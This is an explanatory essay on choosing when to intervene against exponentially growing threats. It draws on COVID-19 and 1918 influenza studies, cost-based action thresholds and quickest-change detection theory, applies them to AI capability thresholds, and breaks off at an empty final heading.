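# When to intervene against a fast-growing system: lessons from epidemic timing for AI thresholds

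## The overseer's problem

Intervention timing is the problem of choosing when to act against something that may be growing fast. Infectious disease is the standard example. Each infected person infects others, so more infections today mean more new infections tomorrow, and an outbreak is easiest to stop while it is still small and hard to detect. Epidemiologists and decision theorists, who study how to choose under uncertainty, have worked out a good deal about when to act in such cases. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) may now face a similar problem.

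Officials in Washington State faced the overseer's problem early in 2020. On 21 January the state had the first confirmed case of COVID-19 in the United States, and for more than a month officials detected only a handful of others. *Predicting the diversity of early epidemic spread on networks* (Allen, Boudreau and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened next: two hospital admissions on 19 February, two deaths on 26 February, and the immediate closure of a high school on 28 February after a student tested positive for a strain linked to the January case. The cases might have come from one thin chain of local infection or from separate arrivals from abroad, and there was too little testing to tell which. Nobody could tell whether the outbreak would die out by itself or become a disaster. Closing schools across the state would have been very disruptive, and unnecessary if the outbreak was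 about to end. Waiting would have provided better data but allowed more infections if the virus was spreading.

A developer or regulator in the health authority's position would watch how capable AI systems are becoming at tasks such as writing software or helping someone make a biological weapon. That ability may be compounding, and the tests for it cover only part of what a system can do and take time to run and interpret. The overseer can demand stronger safeguards, delay a release or halt training, but each of these uses up money, time and goodwill. All of that is wasted if they act before the ability is dangerous, but if they act afterwards they face a larger danger, perhaps from a system many people already have. The decision has the same form as the health authority's, though how closely AI development behaves like an epidemic is a separate question.

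In both epidemics and AI, the overseer is whoever can restrain the growing system, and an intervention is an action that slows, stops or contains the growth but has drawbacks of its own. *Asymmetric limits on timely interventions from noisy epidemic data* (Parag, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) reduces the overseer's task to a choice at each date between acting now and waiting for more information. An overseer who waits today chooses again tomorrow, with one more day of data and possibly a bigger problem.

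### What a delay does

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase at each moment is proportional to its size. The growth rate, r, is that proportion per unit of time. If I(0) people catch a disease on day zero, the number who catch it on day t is

I(t) = I(0) × e^(rt)

and the quantity doubles every (ln 2)/r days, which is roughly 0.69 divided by r. A growth rate of 0.23 per day gives a doubling time of three days. (The rise from one day to the next is then about 26%, slightly more than 23%, because the growth compounds within the day as well.)

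Epidemiologists also use the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, but its speed also depends on how long people stay infectious. In the simplest epidemic model, where people are first susceptible, then infectious, then recovered, the growth rate is r = γ(R − 1), where γ is the rate at which infectious people recover. If people stay infectious for five days on average, γ is 0.2 per day. Infections then double about every three and a half days when R is 2, and about every five weeks when R is 1.1. If people stay infectious for ten days on average, infections double about every week when R is 2.

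If a quantity is growing exponentially, waiting d days multiplies it by 2^(d/doubling time), with the doubling time in days. In the second half of March 2020, known COVID-19 cases in the United States were doubling about every three days. At that rate, waiting two weeks multiplies the number of infections by 2^(14/3), or about 25, so a thousand infections become about twenty-five thousand.

| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 7 days | Doubling every 30 days |
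|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | × 5 | × 2 | × 1.2 |
| 14 days | × 25 | × 4 | × 1.4 |
| 28 days | × 645 | × 16 | × 1.9 |

Only the ratio of the delay to the doubling time matters here. A two-week delay is nearly harmless against something that doubles every month. Whether a committee that meets in two weeks is meeting soon therefore depends on how quickly the system it oversees doubles.

No real quantity grows exponentially forever. Teichman and Zamir (2022) point out in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* that growth in a closed system slows and often traces an S-shaped curve. A virus, for example, runs short of people it can still infect. Early data seldom show when the exponential phase will end. It is also often debatable whether a given process is exponential or merely accelerating.

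### Why intuition runs late

Exponential growth looks slow at first. If one quantity starts at 10 and doubles every three days, and another starts at 10 and gains 10 every day, the doubling quantity is still behind after nine days, at 80 to 100. After thirty days, it is at 10,240 and the other is at 310.

People who extrapolate exponential growth by eye badly underestimate it. In a classic 1975 experiment, the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed participants an index of air pollution over five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) and asked some of them to predict intuitively its value five years later. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the best prediction is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir report that 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

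Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, express the error as a formula. Most people shown numbers extrapolated as if the exponent were about a fifth of its true size, and most people shown a graph extrapolated as if it were about 4%. Someone who starts at 148 and applies a fifth of the exponent, with no other adjustment, reaches about 400. Students did much better with a falling series, such as land per person as a population grows, and about a quarter of them extrapolated it correctly.

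People underestimate exponential growth even when they care about the threat. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the country's case counts for the previous five days. The guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. In another experiment, participants learned the current count and that it was doubling every three days, then forecast the count fifteen days ahead. Those who worked forward in three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who forecast only the final count.

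Teichman and Zamir think this bias helps explain why many governments reacted late to COVID-19. That is plausible, but it goes beyond the experiments, whose participants were mostly students and online volunteers. Officials have models and advisers, as well as other reasons to hesitate. The experiments do support the claim that an overseer working from intuition will tend to expect too little growth. Knowing about the bias does not remove it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that 83% of the people who saw daily growth rates expected others to guess too low, yet they made the same mistake themselves. Giving people doubling times instead of growth rates reduced the bias.

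### Too early, too late, and hindsight

A false alarm is an intervention made before the state of the system warrants it, and late action, which Parag and colleagues call "missed action", is one made after that point. Suppose a health authority has good reason to close schools once 500 people a day are catching the disease. Closing them at 200 a day is a false alarm, even if the number would have passed 500 the following week. Closing them at 2,000 a day is two doublings late, or six days if the number doubles every three days.

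Both definitions concern the state of the system on the day of the intervention, and what happened afterwards is a poor guide to that state. The most common mistake is to conclude from an absence of harm that the alarm was false. Harm may be absent because the intervention worked, or because of luck. Allen and colleagues stress that an outbreak can die out by chance even when R is above 1, because R is an average and the first few infected people may happen to infect nobody.

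The simplest model gives the size of this effect. Follow one infectious person until the first thing happens: either the person recovers, with probability 1/(1 + R), or infects someone else, with probability R/(1 + R). After a recovery the chain is over. After an infection there are two infectious people, and both of their chains must die out. If q is the probability that one person's chain dies out, then

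q = 1/(1 + R) + [R/(1 + R)] × q²

and for R above 1 the solution that applies is q = 1/R. With an R of 2, a single case comes to nothing half the time. Five separate cases all come to nothing about 3% of the time. So a health authority that does nothing about one imported case and gets away with it has learned little about whether doing nothing was wise, and one that acts and then sees no outbreak has not thereby raised a false alarm. The inference fails in the other direction as well. A disaster does not prove late action, since the overseer may have acted in time with a measure that failed.

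An action can also be wrong without being a bad decision. The authority in the example sees only test results, not the 500 infections a day themselves, and the tests catch only some infections, several days late. It can close schools on strong evidence and still be wrong about the state of the epidemic. The closure would then be a false alarm but also a sensible choice, because blame should depend on what the overseer could have known.

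### Probability, cost and three kinds of threshold

An overseer works with probabilities. A prior probability is how likely something seems before a new piece of evidence, and a posterior probability is how likely it seems afterwards. Suppose a health authority puts the chance of local spread at 30%, and then a patient who has not travelled tests positive. Such a finding would turn up 60% of the time if the virus were spreading locally and 10% of the time if it were not, since the test or the patient's account could be wrong. Out of 100 such situations, 30 would involve local spread, and 18 of those would produce the finding. Of the 70 without local spread, 7 would also produce it. The posterior probability of local spread is therefore 18 out of 25, or 72%.

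The overseer turns a probability into a choice by comparing each option's expected loss, which is the sum of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Suppose closing schools causes a loss of 40 units whether or not the virus is spreading, and waiting causes a loss of 100 units if it is spreading and none if it isn't. Waiting is better at the prior of 30%, where its expected loss is 30, but closing is better at the posterior of 72%, where the expected loss from waiting rises to 72. The two options have equal expected losses at 40%.

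That break-even point is the action threshold, η. When the probability that action is needed is above η, acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. In the model of Parag and colleagues, the right time to intervene is the first date on which the posterior probability reaches η, and η depends only on the relative costs of the possible outcomes. The action threshold is one of three different things that people call a threshold.

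Health authorities more often use a trigger in place of the probability calculation. A trigger is an observable event or measured level that sets off an intervention, such as a number of reported cases per day. If tests detect one infection in ten, the authority that wants to act at 500 infections a day would see about 50 reported cases at that level. If η is 40%, the trigger should be a little lower than 50, because the authority need not think it more likely than not that infections have reached 500. If better testing detects one infection in two, the trigger should rise about fivefold while η stays the same. If someone finds a cheaper way to slow the disease, η falls and the trigger should fall with it. A trigger that isn't updated can therefore end up too low or too high.

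In AI policy, a capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards must apply, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Like the 500 infections a day in the epidemic, it is a condition that nobody observes directly. People can observe a score on a test of biological knowledge, and a particular score becomes a trigger when a policy attaches consequences to it. A developer can publish a capability threshold without choosing a trigger score or deciding how probable it must be that a system has reached the threshold before the safeguards apply. That probability depends on how much harm would come from applying the safeguards unnecessarily and from failing to apply them when they are needed.

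## How the costs of the two errors set the threshold for acting

The school-closure example used four costs: 40 units for closing, whether or not the virus is spreading, and either 100 or nothing for waiting. Parag and colleagues give each outcome a symbol, borrowing the true and false positives and negatives of medical testing:

| | Action is needed | Action is not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Act | c_TP (correct action) | c_FP (false alarm) |
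| Wait | c_FN (miss) | c_TN (correct waiting) |

A miss is a failure to act when action is warranted. It delays action, and the length of the delay depends on what the overseer does next.

Let p be the probability, given the data, that action is needed. Acting has an expected cost of p × c_TP + (1 − p) × c_FP, and waiting has an expected cost of p × c_FN + (1 − p) × c_TN. Acting is at least as good as waiting when

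p × (c_FN − c_TP) ≥ (1 − p) × (c_FP − c_TN)

The left side is what acting saves if it is needed, weighted by the chance that it is. The right side is what acting wastes if it is not needed, weighted by the chance of that. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

act when p ≥ η = (c_FP − c_TN) / [(c_FP + c_FN) − (c_TP + c_TN)]

The formula assumes that each error costs more than the correct decision would have in the same situation. For the schools, η is 40/(140 − 40), the same 40% as before.

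Suppose that correct decisions do no harm and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Then the threshold η is 1/21, or about 5%. An overseer who acts exactly at that threshold will be wrong 20 times out of 21, but acting is still a good choice because avoiding one miss makes up for 20 false alarms. If a false alarm is instead 20 times as bad as a miss, η is 20/21, or about 95%.

An intervention causes some loss even when it is needed, and it rarely prevents all the harm, so the threshold for acting depends partly on how well it works. Suppose closing schools prevents only half of the 100 units of loss. If the virus is spreading, closing then leads to a loss of 90 units, 40 from the closure and 50 from the remaining harm, which is just 10 less than doing nothing. This raises the threshold for closing from a 40% chance that the virus is spreading to an 80% chance. If closing prevented less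 than 40% of the harm, it would not be worth doing even if the virus were certain to be spreading. A severe threat justifies a low threshold only if the overseer also has an effective intervention.

### How much evidence the threshold requires

The same rule is easier to apply with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. In that form, the overseer should act when

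p/(1 − p) ≥ (c_FP − c_TN) / (c_FN − c_TP)

Evidence multiplies the odds that action is needed by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if action is needed than if it isn't. The positive test in a patient who had not travelled had a probability of 60% if action was needed and 10% if it wasn't, so its likelihood ratio was 6.

Suppose an authority initially puts the chance of local spread at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. If its threshold for acting is a probability of 1/21, or odds of 1 to 20, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5. One patient who provides evidence that strong is enough. If its threshold is 20/21, it needs a likelihood ratio of 1,980, which would take five independent patients of the same kind. The authority will probably have to wait for those patients, and the outbreak may grow in the meantime.

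### Costs that grow

A fixed threshold is appropriate only if the relative costs of the two errors stay fixed. Suppose a miss and a false alarm cost the same today, but the cost of a miss doubles every period while the cost of a false alarm stays the same. The probability of danger at which the overseer should act starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. After ten periods it is about 0.1%, so even a faint suspicion can justify acting.

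That fall depends on the cost of a false alarm staying constant. If the benefits forgone by acting also double every period, the ratio of the two costs never changes and η stays at 1/2. This could easily happen with AI, because a system that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable may also become more useful, so halting it would forgo more if the danger turned out not to be real. Anyone arguing that growth justifies a lower threshold has to show that the harm from a miss is growing faster than the cost of a false alarm, not only that the technology is advancing quickly.

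The other complication is that a miss is seldom final. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, an outbreak that nobody stops does 20, and acting a week late adds half a unit. An authority that can act next week if it needs to, and will, risks only the half unit by waiting. Its threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%, whereas counting all 20 units as the harm from a miss would give 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. The 67% figure holds only if the authority will know enough next week to avoid the false alarm. If it will know no more than it does now, waiting only postpones the same decision, so the calculation should also include the value of waiting to learn.

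The 5% figure is right for a choice that the overseer cannot revisit. For example, a developer cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) after publishing them, so a miss at that point exposes it to all the harm that follows.

Growth still matters when an overseer can decide again every week, because each week of delay does more damage than the last. Suppose infections double weekly if the virus is spreading locally and die out if it isn't, and an unnecessary week of closure is as bad as 1,000 infections. If a closure is needed, it has to happen eventually, so the harm it does is not a reason to wait. With 100 people infected, waiting a week risks 100 more infections, and the threshold η is 91%. It falls to 50% with 1,000 infected and to 9% with 10,000.

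Parag and colleagues also simulate an authority that does the longer calculation. Every week, an algorithm projects the epidemic with and without a lockdown. It adds up the cost of infections above a tolerable long-run level, a penalty if infections exceed a peak that hospitals can handle, and the cost of the lockdown, giving less weight to later costs. It then chooses the option with the lower total cost. The cost of waiting here is the cost of the best plan that begins with waiting, which may include a lockdown next week.

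The analysis so far assumes only two options. An authority that could also ban large gatherings would have more than one threshold, perhaps a low one for the ban and a higher one for closing schools. Parag and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over unchanged to such cases.

### Watching for a change

An authority that checks new case counts every day is deciding when to act. Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. The data follow one pattern until some unknown moment and a different pattern afterwards, and an observer must raise an alarm soon after the change but not before it. The subject began with factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, as Halme and Koivunen (2026) recount in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, but it also applies to outbreaks. Bayraktar and Poor, in *Quickest Detection of a Minimum of Two Poisson Disorder Times*, point out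 that modellers usually treat the number of infected patients as a Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at some average rate. In this model, an outbreak starts when the rate jumps.

In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for an observer who dislikes both false alarms and delay. Write θ for the time of the change and T for the time of the alarm. The observer wants to minimise

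P(T < θ) + c × E[delay]

where P(T < θ) is the probability of a false alarm, E[delay] is the expected time from the change to the alarm (counting an early alarm as no delay), and c is the cost of one period's delay as a fraction of the cost of a false alarm. Shiryaev assumed that the change has the same small chance, λ, of happening in each period if it has not happened yet. The best rule is then to keep updating the probability that the change has already happened, and to raise the alarm the first time it reaches a fixed level.

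Each update has two steps. Suppose the probability of a change is 5% and λ is 1% per week. After a week, the probability first rises to 5.95%, since the change might have happened in that week. If the week's data have a likelihood ratio of 6, the probability then rises to about 28%. Another week like that takes it to 70%. A quiet week has a likelihood ratio below 1 and pulls the probability back down. An observer who waits until the probability reaches 95% will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, provided the model is right.

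The best level depends on c, λ and how informative the data are, but comparing acting now with waiting one more period gives a floor. Waiting costs c × p on average, because the change may already have happened. It gains λ × (1 − p), because the change may arrive in the meantime and make a false alarm correct. Waiting therefore gains more than it costs while the odds that the change has happened are below λ/c. If λ is 1% a week and a week's delay costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, raising an alarm is not worthwhile below a probability of about 9%. The best level is higher than this floor because waiting also brings more data, which may show that no change has happened.

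Shiryaev's criterion penalizes a false alarm the same amount whether it comes a day early or ten years early. That is harsh on an authority that closes schools a week earlier than necessary. Halme and Koivunen describe an alternative in which the penalty is proportional to how early the alarm was. They report that, under some conditions, the best rule still raises the alarm when the probability reaches a fixed level.

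### When delay costs compound

Shiryaev's criterion also charges the same for every week of delay. That may do for a machine turning out defective parts at a steady rate, but it understates what delay does in an epidemic. Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, replaced the steady charge with one that compounds. In the Bayesian version of his problem, a delay of d periods costs

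c × (e^(rd) − 1)

where r is the growth rate of the losses. If losses double weekly, delays of one, two, three and four weeks cost 1, 3, 7 and 15 times c.

The probability of a change is no longer enough to decide whether to act, because it also matters when the change might have happened. The observer instead tracks the growth-weighted odds set out in Beibel (2000), *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay*. These are the ordinary odds multiplied by the average factor by which losses would have grown since the change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an outbreak has begun, so the ordinary odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. If the outbreak could only have begun today, the weighted odds are also 0.11. If it could only have begun two doublings ago, they are four times as high, at 0.44, and the same 10% is a much stronger reason to act.

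Faster growth also lowers the weighted odds below which raising an alarm is never worthwhile. Gapeev and Shiryaev (2010), in *Bayesian quickest detection problems for some diffusion processes*, prove that raising an alarm is never best while these odds are below λ/(c × r), so doubling the growth rate halves this bound.

Poor also solved a version for an observer with no prior probability, who chooses the average time between false alarms and then minimises the worst-case cost of delay. The classic tool is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a running total of evidence. Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive when the observation fits the change better than it fits normal conditions. The total never drops below zero, and the alarm sounds when it passes a set level. When losses compound, the best rule also adds a constant, r in the notation used here, at every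 step, so the passage of time counts towards the alarm exactly as evidence does. Poor found that the ordinary CUSUM can be "arbitrarily unfavorable" compared with this rule.

In their standard form, these results assume that the data follow known patterns before and after the change, that successive observations are independent given the time of the change, and, in the Bayesian version, that the chance λ is constant. Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Bayesian Sequential Detection with Phase-Distributed Change Time and Nonlinear Penalty*, describes Poor's threshold rule as optimal "under mild conditions" and extends it to changes whose chance varies over time. Beibel proves that exactly one best threshold exists for every positive c and r when a signal with steady random noise is watched continuously. Dayanik and Bayraktar solved the version in which a Poisson rate jumps, which is closest to a count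 of patients.

Gapeev and Shiryaev also require alarm rules to have a finite expected loss, a condition that matters in practice. Suppose a rule has an even chance of detecting an outbreak each week, while losses double weekly. The average time to detection is only two weeks. But the probability of a given delay halves with each extra week while the loss doubles, so every week adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total is infinite. A surveillance system can therefore have a short average delay and still be useless against something that compounds, because nearly all of the expected harm comes from the rare occasions when detection is very slow.

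### The race between growth and evidence

Detection takes longer when each observation provides less evidence of a change. This evidence is usually measured by I, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation after the change. Reaching a likelihood ratio of A takes about (ln A)/I observations. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which studies how quickly a monitor can detect that a language model has started making things up, explains that a stricter limit on false alarms requires more total evidence, and each observation adds only I on average.

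That study estimates I at about 3.5 per token (a word or piece of a word), so making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about two-thirds of a token. Halme and Koivunen simulate a much fainter signal, a shift half the size of the random noise, for which I is 0.125. The same reduction in false alarms then delays detection by about 18 observations. An overseer with daily data of that quality would detect the change about two and a half weeks later, and in that time something that doubles every three days grows about seventyfold.

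A rough calculation shows how the two rates trade off. It is an original illustration and not a published result. Evidence accrues at I per period. Losses start at L and grow at rate r, a false alarm costs F, and A is the likelihood ratio that the overseer requires before acting. The chance of a false alarm is roughly 1/A. Reaching A takes (ln A)/I periods, during which losses multiply by A^(r/I). The overseer therefore wants to minimise

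F/A + L × A^(r/I)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best requirement:

A* = (F × I / (L × r))^(I/(I + r))

If a false alarm costs 100 times the initial loss, the results are as follows.

| Growth rate | Likelihood ratio to require (A*) | Rough chance of a false alarm | Growth in losses before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = I/4 | 121 | 0.8% | × 3.3 |
| r = I | 10 | 10% | × 10 |
| r = 4I | 1.9 | 53% | × 13 |

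The overseer can wait until nearly sure when evidence accrues four times as fast as losses grow, but should act at odds not much better than a coin toss when losses grow four times as fast as evidence accrues, even though the cost of a false alarm is the same. Using the threshold from the wrong row does much more damage when growth is fast. An overseer who requires a ratio of 1.9 when growth is slow incurs about 13 times the minimum expected cost, while one who requires 121 when growth is fast lets losses multiply by more than 200 million, or in practice until growth reaches its limit.

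The approximation is poor when A is small, so the last row shows little more than a direction. If the odds of a change start out even, a likelihood ratio of 1.9 leaves a 34% chance of a false alarm, not 53%. Evidence also arrives in discrete amounts, so a single observation may overshoot such a low requirement.

A more serious fault is that the calculation uses the average delay, although slow detections cause most of the damage. For a signal watched continuously through steady noise, the expected loss from waiting for any fixed likelihood ratio above 1 is infinite once r exceeds I/4. The lower two rows therefore describe an overseer whose delays are always average. A real overseer would need a rule like Poor's, in which elapsed time itself brings an alarm closer.

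Beibel's exact solution supports the idea of a race. In it, growth affects the best threshold only through the ratio of r to I. If λ is a hundredth of I and L is very small compared with F, his formula puts the threshold for the weighted odds at about 3 × F/L when r is I/4, 0.1 × F/L when r equals I, and 0.003 × F/L when r is 4I. The fall is steeper than in the rough calculation. Before any change, the data lower the logarithm of the weighted odds by I per period on average, and growth raises it by r. Once r is larger than I, the weighted odds tend to rise even without a change, so an alarm will eventually come whatever the data show. The best policy then begins to resemble choosing a date to act in advance and moving it as data come in.

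Evidence need not accrue at a constant rate, however. A growing outbreak becomes easier to see because it produces more patients every week. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) studies enemy aircraft and satellites, whose signals also strengthen as they approach, and proves that an adapted CUSUM detects them about as fast as any method can when false alarms must be very rare. If the rate of evidence grows as fast as the losses do, the rough calculation gives a best ratio of F × I/(L × r), where I is now the initial rate. At r = 4I, that ratio is 25 instead of 1.9. An overseer can therefore be more patient with a threat that becomes more visible as it grows than with one that stays hidden.

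Better measurement helps in the same way. *Bayesian changepoint detection for epidemic models*, which applies the probability-threshold rule to simulated epidemics, stresses the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the change relative to the random variation in the data. In the simplest continuous model, the rate of evidence, I, is half the square of that ratio, so halving the noise quadruples it. That is enough to move an overseer from the middle row of the table to the top one.

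### Unknown costs and priors

One objection is that nobody knows the costs and probabilities needed to set the threshold. When schools close, children lose learning and parents lose work, and people disagree about how to weigh those losses against deaths. For AI, there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate either the cost of a miss or the prior probability that a catastrophe is coming. An overseer could therefore choose almost any action threshold and then find cost estimates to justify it.

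Parag and colleagues reply that an overseer who does not know the exact costs can still test how different values would change the decision. Suppose officials agree only that a miss is between 5 and 50 times as costly as a false alarm. The action threshold then lies between 2% and 17%. Officials should act if the probability that action is needed is 30% and wait if it is 1%. Their disagreement about the ratio affects the decision only if the probability is between 2% and 17%.

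Uncertainty about the prior sometimes matters less than expected. Halme and Koivunen ran Shiryaev's rule under two assumptions about how often changes happen, once every 1,000 periods and once every 50. After they adjusted both versions to have the same average time between false alarms, the two performed similarly, as did a related rule that uses no prior. But the simulation covered one simple change in a long stream of data, and an overseer with little data depends much more on the prior.

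An observer can also drop the assumption of a constant chance of change. Bayraktar and Sezer, in *Quickest Detection for a Poisson Process with a Phase-type Change-time Distribution*, find the best rule for a family of priors flexible enough to approximate any pattern of timing, though the observer still has to choose a prior from that family. Krishnamurthy's proof that a threshold rule is best holds across a range of inputs, so an overseer can be right about the form of the rule while unsure of its settings.

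Even with rough numbers, the rule shows which way to move the trigger. The threshold η rises as false alarms become more harmful and falls as misses do. A higher prior doesn't change η but reduces the evidence needed to reach it, so an overseer who comes to think the danger is more likely should lower the trigger. A health authority that learns a new variant is deadlier should also lower its existing trigger, because misses have become more harmful.

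A threshold based on the relative costs of the two errors is less useful when people's estimates of those costs differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm has an action threshold of 33%, while someone who thinks it is 2,000 times as bad has one of 0.05%. They can agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to act at any probability between those two figures. Unless new tests could move the probability outside that range, the two people would do better to argue about the costs.

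## What late action costs

An overseer who acts late against exponential growth applies the same intervention to a larger problem. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* that, in England's first wave, confirmed cases grew by about 21% a day before restrictions took effect in March 2020 and shrank by about 4% a day once the lockdown took effect. A week of growth at 21% a day multiplies cases by 3.8. If a lockdown works equally well whenever it starts, starting it a week later leads to about 3.8 times as many cases and deaths, whereas starting it a week too early adds one week of closure.

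A late lockdown must also last longer, because infections usually fall more slowly than they rose. If they grow at rate r before an intervention and shrink at rate s during it, each day of delay adds r/s days to the time needed to bring them down to a given level. With the English figures, r/s is about 4.7, so a week's delay adds about 33 days. Arnold and colleagues got nearly the same answer from a full simulation, in which acting a week earlier cut the lockdown from 69 days to 35. Delaying a lockdown to spare people its harms may therefore increase those harms.

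Delay can also make an intervention insufficient. Suppose a health authority's contact tracers can handle 200 new cases a day, and tracing every case is enough to stop the outbreak. If there are 100 new cases a day and the number grows by 21% a day, it exceeds their capacity within four days. After two weeks they can reach only one new case in seven, and the authority needs harsher measures. Arnold and colleagues note that few countries had enough capacity in early 2020 to control COVID-19 by testing, tracing and isolation alone. Most governments turned to restrictions on everyone.

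At the start of an outbreak, waiting also reduces the chance that it will die out by itself. Allen and colleagues estimated how quickly that chance fell in the United States. They assumed that each infected person infects 2.5 others on average, with a few people causing most of the infections. They used each state's case count and the number of four-day generations of infection since its first case to calculate the probability that its epidemic would survive. In most states, that probability rose from below 20% to above 80% in about two generations.

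A simpler calculation with the same assumptions shows why the change is so abrupt. About 72% of infected people infect nobody, and a single infected person has only a 14% chance of starting a lasting epidemic. With eleven infected people, the chance is 81%, and at the average growth rate, one infection becomes eleven in about ten days. The state estimates are rough because they rely on cases recorded when the United States was testing very little. Allen and colleagues also plot only seven states, as an exploration rather than a test of their model.

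### When the multiplication stops

Delay stops multiplying the damage when the epidemic runs short of people to infect. In the simplest model, infections peak once the share of people still susceptible has fallen to 1/R₀, where R₀ is the reproduction number at the start, when everyone is susceptible. The share of the population infectious at that peak is

1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀

which is 30% when R₀ is 3. By then another 37% have already recovered. An authority that has waited this long loses less by waiting another week, but only because there is less left to prevent.

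England was a long way from that point in 2020. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimates that by early December the virus had infected 7.6% of people in the South West and 22.3% in London. The paper concludes that immunity did very little to end the first wave. It mattered more in November, when the second lockdown was looser and schools stayed open. R fell to 0.88 during that lockdown, and the paper estimates that it would have been 1.05 without the immunity from the first wave.

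Growth can also slow because people stay at home out of fear before anyone orders them to. On the island of Ireland, contacts were already falling before the second lockdown. In simulations from *Estimating time-dependent contact*, moving that lockdown a week earlier had no clear effect on hospital admissions over the next 50 days, although earlier lockdowns reduced admissions substantially in most of the other cases. Extending the early growth rate to estimate the harm from a delay will overstate that harm if people would have changed their behaviour anyway.

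### A week late and a week early

Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, asked when to start an intervention that a society can sustain only for a limited time. In their main example, R₀ is 3, people stay infectious for 14 days on average, and the intervention lasts 28 days. The aim is to minimize the peak share of people who are infectious, because hospitals are under the most strain at the peak.

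They prove that the optimal intervention has two phases. It first holds R at exactly 1, which keeps the number of infectious people level while the number of susceptible people falls, and then stops all transmission. No government could control people's contacts that precisely, so they also tested two simpler interventions. The fixed intervention cuts transmission by the same proportion throughout, and full suppression stops all transmission for the whole 28 days. With perfect timing, the optimal and fixed interventions both reduce the peak from about 30% of the population to under 15%, and full suppression reduces it to well under 20%.

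However, the best time to start is during steep growth, because all these strategies tolerate some infections now in order to have fewer later. An authority that starts a week after that moment barely lowers the peak, particularly if it uses full suppression. Infections peak on the day the intervention begins, so nothing the authority does afterwards can lower that peak.

Starting a week early also does harm, because infections surge again when the measures end. This second surge is smaller and slower than the one that follows a late start, because some people have become immune by then. It also comes later, which gives the authority a chance to correct its mistake.

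A short intervention can come too early. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the authority uses its 28 days of full suppression when almost nobody is infected. The number of infectious people falls by 86%, then grows back in only 14 days. The authority has gained six weeks, but nearly everyone is still susceptible and the peak is still close to 30%. The delay may be useful because, as Morris and colleagues point out, hospitals can expand, treatments may arrive, and epidemiologists will know the disease better. The intervention may even end the epidemic if infections are few enough to reach zero, a possibility that the model's equations leave out. Acting earlier is better for a country trying to eliminate local transmission, as Vietnam, Taiwan and New Zealand did for a time with COVID-19.

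Morris and colleagues conclude that an intervention should be "strong, early, and ideally sustained". Strength matters most when an authority is already very late, because full suppression is then its best remaining option. Sustained measures help because they make timing errors less harmful. By the formula above, a mild measure that lowers R₀ from 3 to 2.25 for the whole epidemic would reduce the peak to about 20%. A perfectly timed 28-day intervention does better, but an even slightly mistimed one does much worse. The mild measure also lengthens the initial doubling time from about five days to about eight, so an authority that combines it with a strong intervention loses less if the strong one starts late.

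The authority in this model knows everything about the disease and makes mistakes only about timing, so a real one would probably do worse. The fixed 28-day limit is more questionable. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, point out that people will tolerate drastic measures for longer if they believe the disease is deadlier. An overseer who holds back a strong intervention, expecting the public to tire of it soon, could therefore misjudge how long people will accept it. The right date also depends on the goal, since an intervention meant to lower the peak should start earlier than one meant to reduce total infections.

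A single date may not suit a whole country. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, note that a measure triggered everywhere at once can come too early in some places and too late in others. Knock and colleagues estimate that the epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than in the rest of England. In their model, delaying the national lockdown by a week would have raised deaths by 117% in London but by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, where the epidemic was less advanced.

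### Comparisons between cities in 1918

During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American cities closed schools, churches and theatres at different stages of their epidemics, so the effects of early and late action can be compared. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007) studied 17 cities and found that those that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about 50% lower than the others, but their total excess deaths were only about 20% lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weaker. Few cities kept their measures for more than six weeks. Markel and colleagues (2007) compared 43 cities and found that those that acted earlier had later and lower peaks and fewer deaths overall, though the correlations with peak and total deaths were modest.

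The economist Robert Barro reanalysed the American cities in 2020. He too found that the measures flattened the peak, but he found no statistically significant effect on total deaths, and suggested that the measures, which lasted about a month on average, were too short. The model of Morris and colleagues would predict roughly this result. Reanalysis cannot fully correct for the fact that cities did not choose their dates at random. Influenza reached the east coast first, so cities further west had more warning, and they may also have had fewer deaths for other reasons.

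### Rerunning the pandemic with a different date

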